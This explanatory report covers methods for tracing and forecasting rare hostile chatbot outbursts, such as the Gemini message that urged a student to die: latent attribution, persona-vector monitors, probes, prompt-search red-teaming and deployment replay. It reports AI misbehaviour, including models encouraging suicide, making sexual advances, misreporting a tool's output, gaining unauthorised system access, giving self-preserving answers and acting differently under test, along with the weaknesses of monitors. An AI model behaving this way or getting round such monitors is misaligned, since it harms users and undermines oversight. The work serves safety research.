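Nobody appears to have published an attribution for an outburst reported by a user. Google and Tencent have the models, logs and training data, so they could attempt one. An ordinary attribution would probably return a great many insults and stories, each with a tiny influence, and would explain only why the model was able to write the message. A more useful version would define $\phi$ as the hostile reply's log-probability in the original conversation minus its log-probability with a suspected cue removed. If the highest-scoring documents contained both abuse and leftover quiz labels, that would be evidence of a learned trigger.

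## What can a model's activations show?

Training-data attribution could explain why a model was able to write a hostile reply. Activations could explain more about why it wrote one in a particular conversation, because the model computes them from that conversation. Researchers would have to show which patterns in the activations raised the probability of the hostile reply relative to an ordinary reply to the same context.

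Without that comparison, a list of active patterns explains little. Reddy had asked Gemini several questions about the abuse of old people, so patterns for hitting, neglect and intimidation were probably active during its polite replies too. A pattern helps explain the outburst only if it favoured the hostile message over the answer "False" with a sentence of explanation.

### Scoring each latent

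Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how they made this comparison at OpenAI. They worked with SAE latents. OpenAI researchers had found the "toxic persona" latent by comparing a model before and after bad training. The newer method needs only one model, which suits outbursts better because a production chatbot usually has no badly trained twin. It has six steps:

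1. Sample replies to the same prompt until there is a bad one, $C$, and a good one, $C'$.
2. Record the activation $a_t$ at a middle layer for every token $t$ of the prompt.
3. Compute the gradient $g_t$ of the loss $L$ for reply $C$. The loss falls as the reply becomes more probable, and the gradient gives the effect of small changes in $a_t$ on it.
4. Estimate how much each latent $i$ contributed at each token:

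$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

5. Average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the prompt's tokens, do the same for $C'$, and subtract the good reply's score from the bad one's. Average the differences over many pairs of replies.
6. Steer a model with each of the 100 highest-scoring latents and have another model grade the new replies.

In the formula, $d_i$ is the latent's direction and $\bar a$ is its average activation over a wide range of prompts. The first factor is negative if more of the latent would make the reply more probable, and the second is how far the latent is above its usual level. The minus sign makes the score positive for a latent above its usual level that makes the reply more probable. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the latent returned to its usual level. Measuring that rise directly takes a separate run of the model for each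 of the about 2 million latents OpenAI typically uses, while one gradient gives an estimate for all of them.

Here is the calculation for one latent, with invented numbers and activations of only two numbers each (real ones have thousands). Let $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\bar a = (1, 0.5)$, and suppose that the activation at the stray word "Listen" in Reddy's last message was $(3, 4)$. The latent is then above its usual level by

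$$(a_t-\bar a)\cdot d = 2\times 0.6 + 3.5\times 0.8 = 4.$$

If the gradient for the hostile reply is $(-0.1, -0.3)$, then $g_t\cdot d = -0.3$ and the score is $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$. If the gradient for an ordinary reply is $(0.15, -0.05)$, then $g_t \cdot d = 0.05$ and the score is $-0.2$. With two more tokens from the prompt, the results might be:

| Prompt token | Latent above its usual level by | Score for hostile reply | Score for ordinary reply | Difference |
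|---|---|---|---|---|
| social | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Listen | 4 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| age | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.5** |

If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the reply's probability, the difference of 1.4 means that returning the latent to its usual level at "Listen" would reduce the ratio of the hostile reply's probability to the ordinary reply's by a factor of about four. At "social" the latent raised both probabilities by the same factor, so it did not change the ratio.

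Averaging over tokens could hide a brief trigger. In a conversation of 3,000 tokens, the same peak at "Listen" would add less than 0.0005 to the average, and a latent that was slightly active throughout could easily rank higher. Someone investigating a single outburst should therefore also look at the scores for each token.

### The "provocative" latent

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models with known faults. OpenAI had trained the first on inaccurate health information, and it had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned replies, and many of the 100 highest-scoring latents were associated with words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "pathetic". The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and for this one they used 148 pairs.

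In both cases, steering with many of the top latents made the faulty model behave better or a well-behaved model behave worse. For comparison, the researchers picked the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a well-behaved one. Fewer of these changed the behaviour when used for steering, and the average change was smaller.

In both studies, steering with the same latent had the largest effect of any latent tested. It raised misalignment by 53% (presumably percentage points, since the steered model had shown no misaligned behaviour before) and undesirable validation by 40%. The latent was associated with words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and was most active on emotionally charged political writing. Under steering, the model wrote aggressive text that often used violent or extreme rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative"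 latent.

If Gemini has a similar latent, it would be an obvious possible cause of the 2024 message, which was extreme and theatrical. Finding it active would help explain the message's tone, but not why Gemini turned against the student. Neither study measured hostility toward users, and the latent also promoted excessive agreement with them, so it seems to represent an over-the-top style that can accompany very different behaviour.

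A companion post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the latents that became much less active after training on bad advice. Several of the most useful represented answers in question-and-answer text or practical advice. Restoring the latent whose activity had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making their replies incoherent. This "assistant persona" latent is normally most active on the last token of the marker that opens an assistant's message.

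Investigators could check the latent's activity just before the first word of a hostile reply, but low activity would not fully explain the hostility. In OpenAI's experiments, suppressing many of the protective latents made a normal model misaligned only to a limited extent, and suppressing the assistant latent mostly made answers creative and whimsical. Work on the Assistant Axis also found that moving away from the assistant persona did not always make a model hostile. A hostile reply may require both a weakened assistant persona and something that promotes hostility.

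### Persona vectors as monitors

A company could also watch activations while a chatbot is running. Chen and colleagues introduced a way to do this in 2025 with persona vectors, the patterns that control character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can extract such a vector automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. For hostility, the software would instruct the model to be hostile in one set of replies and not in another. It would then compute

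$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x\in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x\in D_t^-} h_\ell(x).$$

Here $t$ is the trait rather than a token, $D_t^+$ and $D_t^-$ are the replies with and without it, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ over reply $x$. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this formula to 53 traits in open models, using 40 prompts to elicit each trait.

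The software scores a new reply by projecting the reply's activations onto the vector, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, uses the average layer 20 activation over the reply. Engineers can also use the vector to steer the model.

A monitor based on this score has two likely weaknesses. The vector comes from hostility that researchers requested, so a villain in a user's story might trigger the monitor as easily as a real outburst. Also, a score averaged over the whole reply comes too late to stop that reply, while token-by-token scores would be noisier.

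A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, could learn from real outbursts instead. Companies have very few of these and many polite replies. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) studied this imbalance and found that adding many good examples to a very small number of bad ones generally worked better than using equal numbers. Probes also needed fewer bad examples in larger models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers Google's work on its own chatbot, presents probes as a promising alternative to monitors that read text, which can be slow and expensive. But that work is about users who misuse the model, so its probes might not detect abuse by the model in a homework chat.

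### How well monitors detect unfamiliar failures

Monitors can miss kinds of failure that were not in their training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues measured this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026). They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested them on those seven. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations triggered an alarm.

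They also added two detectors for unfamiliar text. One measured perplexity, which is how surprising a conversation is to a language model trained on safe conversations. The other used the guard model's own activations. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations for safe training conversations, the detector computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation $h$:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

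This distance counts a deviation more heavily if safe conversations rarely vary in that direction. To measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text, the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili. These are the results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B:

| Monitor | Failures detected, average of seven sets | "Controlling" replies detected | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
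|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 88.1% | 10.9% |
| With activation distance | 44.8% | 87.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 89.7% | 97.8% |

The "controlling" set, inspired by the 2023 incident in which Bing's chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife, is the closest to an outburst. Its replies suggest that the assistant wants to control the user. Detection was high even without the extra detectors. Once perplexity was included, activation distance added only 1.6 points on this set, and it made the monitor flag nearly all harmless Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the activation detector's training data reduced its false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%.

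A company can fix false alarms this way only for harmless oddities it has already noticed. Stray text from a quiz page might set off the detector even when the chatbot answers normally. The detector also uses the guard model's activations rather than the chatbot's, so it can't show why the chatbot wrote something.

Like an output filter, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would block far too many ordinary replies, about 10 million in every billion. It could still help choose which logged replies a slower, more accurate system should check.

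### Where attribution scores can mislead

Computing attribution scores requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the exact context. In practice, only the companies can do this for the Gemini and Yuanbao cases. Outsiders can study open models instead. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which includes sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models and tools for their chat versions. Researchers could use it to look for the source of Gemma's frustration under repeated rejection.

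The method also requires both a hostile and an ordinary reply. If the hostile reply never recurs, investigators could use the original from the logs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend scoring replies that the model itself produced, and the logged message meets this condition if the company still has the same model. But one hostile message is much weaker evidence than 35 or 148 pairs, because averaging over pairs removes the effects of incidental wording. If the only message is a speech containing the word "burden", a latent for speeches or for that word might score highly even if it has nothing to do with hostility.

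Computing the loss over an entire repetitive message could also obscure how the message began. Investigators could instead compute it for the opening tokens alone to find what made the hostile start more likely.

The linear approximation can also fail, because it assumes that the gradient stays roughly the same as the latent returns to its usual level. Suppose a latent's effect follows the curve $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which levels off as $x$ grows, and the latent is at $x = 6$ instead of its usual 0. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the method predicts a change of $6 \times 0.0025 = 0.015$. The real change is $s(6) - s(0) \approx 0.498$, more than 30 times as large. A latent that was essential to the hostile reply could therefore get a low score. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over several points between the two levels, reduces this error but takes more computation.

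Gradient estimates have done well in simpler tests. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off individual latents in four combinations of models and autoencoders. When this had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91–97% of cases. The correlation between a latent's activity and the answer predicted it in only 17–35%. In one example, a model was completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the latent that ranked first by a correlation-based method barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. A company that looked for latents that are often active during hostile replies could easily pick the wrong ones. These tests used short answers, though, so the gradient may not predict effects as well for a message of 75 to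 100 tokens.

Steering can show that a latent is able to make a model hostile, but not that the latent was active during a particular outburst. Attribution partly addresses this by giving high scores only to latents that were unusually active in the context. Investigators could then set each of the top 100 latents to its usual level in the original conversation and measure how much less probable the hostile message becomes. This takes 100 runs instead of 2 million, and it measures each latent's effect directly instead of relying on a linear estimate.

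Even then, chance could have played a part. A latent that raised the probability of the outburst from one in 10 million to one in a million would have made it ten times more likely, but the model would still almost always have replied politely.

### When an active latent is not the cause

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how active latents can suggest the wrong explanation. In one test, a software tool gave the model the wrong answer to a math problem, 492 instead of 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Latents related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had meant to deceive.

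The researchers then used an attribution graph, which traces how features in earlier layers influence later ones and the output. It showed that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question and used that result instead of the tool's. The deception latents became active only after the model had written the corrected number, so they did not cause the false report, though they may have reflected the model's recognition that it was false. Similarly, a hostility latent that becomes active after the first insult may only be a response to the insult.

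In another case in the system card, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The message was about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while the writer's mother slept in the next room, and it contained no direct sign that the writer spoke Russian. But a latent for Russia became active at the word "next", near the start of the message. In all five language switches that Anthropic examined, the model represented the other language long before writing in it. An outburst might have a similar early sign in the activations, even when the conversation looks innocent to readers.

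Attribution graphs are also approximations, and standard ones miss when a small change switches a latent on or off. This can happen in autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of latents active at each token. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that switching off one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. A corrected graph predicted the changes in latents much better but, in the one task tested, predicted the effect on the model's output less accurately. Li used small models, so the size of the problem in a commercial chatbot is unknown.

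*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether reading a model's activations helps to identify the causes of its behaviour in ordinary conversations. The researchers collected unexpected behaviour by AI models and ran experiments to find which prompt changes removed it. In one case, Gemma misstated the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. A separate AI model then predicted, without running the experiments, whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

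This predictor did no better with tools that read activations than with the transcript alone. This was true of sparse autoencoders and of two tools that describe activations in words. The tools usually detected the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. Descriptions from one of the two word-based tools stated the link explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

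The predictor could only read activations, so the study did not test steering or other interventions. The study also examined behaviour common enough to count in 30 replies, unlike a rare outburst. Given these differences, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as "suggestive evidence" until an experiment confirms them.

### Has anyone analysed a real outburst this way?

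Nobody appears to have published an activation analysis of an outburst from a production chatbot. Google did not mention any such work in its public statements on the Gemini message, and neither did Tencent in the explanations reported by The Star in January and in TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). Either company may have done such an analysis privately.

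The closest public investigations concern other kinds of misbehaviour. In 2026 Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Its researchers had the weights, the full transcripts and several interpretability tools, but they said the activations were only weak evidence that some of the models' statements did not match their internal state. One tool, which describes activations in words, can invent details. The researchers trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because they had more experience interpreting those.

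The Gemini message came with no published reasoning, so an analysis of its activations would have less to check against.

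## Can testing find outbursts before users do?

Activation analysis usually starts after a user has received the abuse. Developers would rather find hostile replies before release. They can search for prompts that make a model misbehave, or estimate how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. In the earlier formula for the outburst rate, $r = \sum_c P(c)\,q(c)$, developers who search are looking for contexts with a high tail probability $q(c)$, while an estimate of the rate must also reflect how often each context comes up, $P(c)$.

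The two methods can give very different impressions of the same model. A search may find a prompt that produces insults half the time but that no user will ever type. A sample of a million ordinary conversations may contain no insults, even though the chatbot's users will receive dozens a day.

### Searching for prompts

Searching for rare behaviour is hard because nearly every attempt fails. Suppose an AI agent writes test prompts and gets a reward only when the model turns hostile. If the model stays polite for the first 10,000 prompts, the agent can't tell which came closest to provoking hostility.

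Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a way around this in 2025. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page that describes the work, explains that it gives the agent a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's replies fit a description written in ordinary language. Transluce calls this a propensity bound. The simplest bound of this general kind uses a set $H$ of hostile replies that testers have written or collected:

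$$q(c) \ \ge\ \sum_{x\in H} P(x\mid c).$$

The true tail probability is at least this large because the model could also be hostile in ways outside $H$. Testers can compute the sum without waiting for the model to produce any of these replies. If a change to the prompt raises the sum from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-25}$, the agent learns that the change helped, even though it will never see such a reply.

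Transluce used its bound to train agents that write realistic prompts, and tested them on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led some of these models to encourage self-harm, so Gemini is not the only model that can do this without an obvious jailbreak. But a prompt that an agent found through a long search may be very unusual, even if it looks ordinary.

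*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection from July 2026, catalogues over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, with more than 175,000 transcripts. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. The researchers, who work at Transluce, searched for these patterns in two ways. One method had access to the model's internals and gradually evolved prompts toward a behaviour. The other generated many prompts and tested them all.

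A search of this kind exploits any mistake in the judge that scores the replies. The first judge for self-harm, for example, counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. People therefore reviewed the transcripts the search found, and an AI agent revised the judge's list of yes-or-no questions until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers'. The researchers then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many more replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them.

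In one transcript, a user with very large medical bills described the strain on his family and asked how he could help them. A Qwen3.6 model told him to end his life, but in the same reply gave him a crisis line and asked him not to act on such thoughts. He had not asked whether he should die, so the reply arguably fits the definition of an outburst, although its tone was compassionate. But his message had presented him as a burden and asked for a "final piece of advice", so the model was following its suggestion, whereas Reddy's true-or-false questions suggested nothing of the kind.

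In another example, a user who had spent three hours scrubbing a kitchen floor asked which cleaner works best on grout. Inkling answered the question and then made a sexual advance. The user's message was innocent, but it mentioned being on hands and knees and getting dirty, which may have been enough to prompt a different kind of text. If so, an ordinary conversation could contain a trigger for hostility that neither the user nor a later reader would notice.

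Chowdhury and colleagues say they can't yet explain well why the Qwen model encouraged suicide, or why DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about a lifeboat in Russian. They suggest testing which parts of a prompt matter, tracing the behaviour to training data and using interpretability tools. These methods would be easier to apply to WeirdChat than to the Gemini message, because anyone can download the models and many of the behaviours recur often enough to study. A reply that a model gives 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs.

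The catalogue covers only behaviours that a single user message can bring out. It would miss an outburst that depended on 19 earlier exchanges, as Gemini's may have done, or on a second failed attempt at an image. Its rates also apply to prompts that the researchers chose for bringing out the behaviour. A 1% rate for one prompt does not measure how many users will send anything like it.

Testers can also search over replies instead of prompts. They bias the model's token choices toward the behaviour, then check how probable the resulting reply is under the unbiased model. Angell and colleagues did something similar with steering. This can produce an example of a failure that ordinary sampling would almost never show.

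### Simulated users in crisis

Some testers write realistic conversations instead of searching for the worst prompt. Transluce published a study of this kind in August 2026, covering 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. AI-simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania held over 50,000 conversations with the models, and the study measured 14 kinds of behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns to make the simulated users more realistic, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

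Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis. Axios reports that they were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. They still had trouble with less direct cases, such as when a user who seemed distressed asked for fiction about suicide. Helpful and harmful content increasingly appeared in the same reply, as in the WeirdChat example.

The improvement is relevant to outbursts because the worst known message urged its reader to die. However, the simulated users raised suicide or showed clear signs of illness, and many of the remaining failures involved helping with something the user had requested. A model could pass all these tests and still become hostile toward a student asking about retirement. The study also averaged only about 650 conversations per variant, far too few to detect a rare outburst.

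### How much a clean test can rule out

A simple calculation shows how much testers can learn from a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a model's true outburst rate is $r$ and testers draw $n$ independent replies from ordinary use. The chance that none is hostile is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

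If testers see no outbursts in $n$ replies, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Replies with no outburst | 95% upper limit on the rate | Outbursts per billion replies at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 700,000 | 1 in 233,000 | about 4,300 |
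| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If a variant in Transluce's study had no failures in 650 conversations, it could still fail in about one of every 217 similar conversations. The study set out to measure much more common failures.

The rule depends on two assumptions. The test conversations must resemble real ones, so 30 million polite answers to well-formatted questions can't set a limit for users who paste in stray text from a web page. The judge must also recognise outbursts. If it catches only a share $s$ of them, the limit rises to about $3/(sn)$. For 30 million replies, a judge that catches one in ten would raise the limit from one in 10 million to one in a million. A clean result from a judge like StrongREJECT's would be almost no evidence that outbursts are rare, because it scores only how much a reply helps a malicious user.

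Engineers can apply the same rule to a single conversation. If they run it 300 times and get no hostile reply, the tail probability in that context, $q(c)$, is probably below 1%. This limit does not apply to the overall rate.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Testers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how close each prompt came to producing the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a prompt's chance of producing a given behaviour its elicitation probability, the same quantity as $q(c)$. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the researchers studied how those probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

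Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. $Q(1{,}000)$ is then roughly the risk of the worst prompt in a thousand. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of this quantity often follows a power law,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-k},$$

where $A$ and $k$ depend on the model, the behaviour and the kind of prompt. They make a forecast in four steps:

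1. Measure the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 prompts.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each probability $p$ into the score $-\log(-\log p)$.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Testers measure 1,000 prompts, and the forecast supplies the last three rows:

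| Number of prompts $n$ | $Q(n)$, roughly the risk of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Written as powers of ten, the first two values are $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$. The exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the next values are $10^{-4}$, $10^{-2.67}$ and $10^{-1.78}$. Nobody would see a hostile reply during this test, because even the worst of the 1,000 prompts produces one only once in a million runs. Yet the worst of a million prompts is forecast to produce one about once in 60 runs.

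Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release a model that is less safe than it seems.

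A second experiment was closer to ordinary use because its prompts were not attacks. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, choosing between two prepared answers is very different from writing an insult.

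One problem with outbursts would be measuring their probabilities. For most of the chemical requests, the researchers had a particular harmful sentence in mind and could compute its probability in a single run. An insult can take countless forms, so testers would have to sample replies, and 100 or even 500 samples per prompt would nearly always contain none. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which takes less computation and which Angell and colleagues later used.

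The forecast also relies on the riskiest prompts in a small sample being milder versions of the riskiest prompts in a large one. If hostility depended on a learned cue that appeared in one conversation in 10 million, the ten riskiest of 1,000 prompts would show no sign of it, and extending the line through them would badly misestimate the real risk. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Their largest test covered only 500,000 queries, so nobody knows whether the same lines hold over billions.

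### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduced a method called RARETRAP, which approaches a rare failure through a series of less extreme ones. It needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial chatbots. They measured runaway length and endless repetition rather than hostility.

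To find replies of at least 20,000 tokens, the software sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that led to the longest replies. It then makes small changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the reply stays above the length that separated the top tenth from the rest. This gives a new set of 1,000 in which long replies are much more common. The software repeats the process until enough replies pass the target. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, and $n_F$ of the $N$ replies in the last of $m$ sets reach the target, the estimated probability is

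$$\hat p = 0.1^{\,m-1}\times\frac{n_F}{N}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the replies in the fourth set reached 20,000 tokens, which gives an estimated rate of $0.001 \times 0.335$, or roughly one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 replies. Plain random sampling would have produced about one such reply from that many attempts, too few for a reliable estimate. In the four cases where the researchers compared the two methods, the average RARETRAP estimate fell within the margin of error of plain sampling.

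The probability applies only to the random prompts the software generates. The software uses a second model to turn random numbers into 40-token strings, and changing that model sometimes changed the estimate a hundredfold. An Anthropic safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts in the first set for Claude, which would be very unlikely with ordinary messages. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the failures occur in use.

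Testers could adapt the method to hostility if they had a score that rose steadily from neutral to curt to abusive. Length already provides such a score, since a reply of 2,000 tokens is a useful step toward one of 20,000. It is less clear that curt replies are a step toward death wishes. Yuanbao's question about whether the user could debug his own code might be only slightly harsher than ordinary impatience, but Gemini's 19 earlier replies showed no sign of its outburst. If severe outbursts occur in different contexts from mild rudeness, a search that starts with mild rudeness and looks for steadily worse replies will miss them.

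RARETRAP is better suited to repetitive spirals like Gemini's in 2025. Some of the runaway replies that Eshra and colleagues collected contain statements that the model is confused, stuck or repeating itself, but continue anyway.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to learn how a new model will behave with users is to give it conversations that users have already had. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's version of this method. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a new one. Another model checks these replies for known and unknown kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real traffic and compares the results with its pre-release forecast.

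*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was much larger. The researchers forecast that the model would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

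Two of the 20 categories come closest to outbursts. These are their rates per 100,000 replies for three successive models:

| Model | Harassment, forecast | Harassment, actual | Self-harm, forecast | Self-harm, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The actual harassment rate was 1.7 to 1.9 times the forecast each time. Because the error was so steady, OpenAI could correct its next forecast by multiplying it by about 1.8, though three models are not many to base a correction on. The uncorrected forecast for GPT-5.4 was worse than assuming that the model would behave like GPT-5.2, whose harassment rate had been 56.0. Across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better on average than this assumption. It was more useful when behaviour changed a lot. In 13 cases where the rate of some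 disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts did so seven times.

None of the actual figures is an outburst rate, because the list has no category for unprovoked hostility toward the user. Williams and colleagues define harassment as abusive, hostile or threatening content directed at a person or group, so an insulting message about a neighbour counts even if the user requested it. The self-harm category covers unsafe assistance, usually after the user has raised the subject. If ChatGPT had insulted its own users without cause in 63 of every 100,000 replies, outbursts would be too common to make the news. OpenAI could add a category for unprovoked hostility by writing new instructions for the judge.

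Replayed conversations include the pasted fragments, odd formatting and abrupt changes of subject that testers wouldn't think to invent. They are also harder to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. So a model that behaves better when it detects a test is less likely to change its behaviour during a replay.

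The study left out conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, business accounts and software that uses the models directly, so it would miss an outburst that depended on an uploaded document. It also generated only one new reply per conversation, so it couldn't show whether one hostile reply would lead to another.

Web pages also make replay difficult, because a page that poisoned a context last month may have changed since. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of tools such as file systems and network services. Given access to the original session, the code and a database of past tool responses, the model imitated them well enough that a judge comparing the simulated session with the real one did no better than guessing.

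### How many outbursts could pass unnoticed?

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The company sampled roughly 200,000 conversations from each of three earlier models, so a behaviour that occurs at that rate would appear about once in each sample.

For a popular chatbot, one in 200,000 is a high rate. Jones and colleagues wrote in 2025 that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. For every billion messages,

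$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{200{,}000} = 5{,}000.$$

A service that handles a billion messages a day could therefore produce almost 5,000 outbursts a day without exceeding the floor.

The real number is probably far below 5,000 a day, at least for severe outbursts. At that rate, even if only one recipient in 1,000 posted the message and attracted attention, there would be five public cases a day. Google and Tencent have confirmed three in about two years. Mild insults, which users rarely report, may be much more common.

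OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one, while a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily. The company concludes that it still needs deliberate attacks on its models and tests aimed at rare risks.

Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to detect rarer outbursts: testers replay more of the conversations that seem risky, then correct for the imbalance. If stray web-page text appeared in 1% of conversations and all outbursts happened there, replaying only those conversations would make outbursts 100 times as common in the sample. Testers could then detect an overall rate of one in 20 million, instead of one in 200,000, with the same number of replies. But this works only if they have guessed correctly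 which conversations are risky. If the outbursts came from an overloaded server or a long quarrel about an image, the sample could miss all of them.

Outside researchers can run a rougher version of the same test. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to compare models on common problems. But even if all 100,000 replies were polite, the rule of three would only put the upper limit on the outburst rate at about one in 33,000.

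### Watching conversations after release

Developers have far more data once a model is in use, and some failures appear only then. No pre-release test of Grok's model could have caught the instructions that xAI accidentally restored to its context in July 2025. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. They note that changes to system prompts and other settings may partly explain this.

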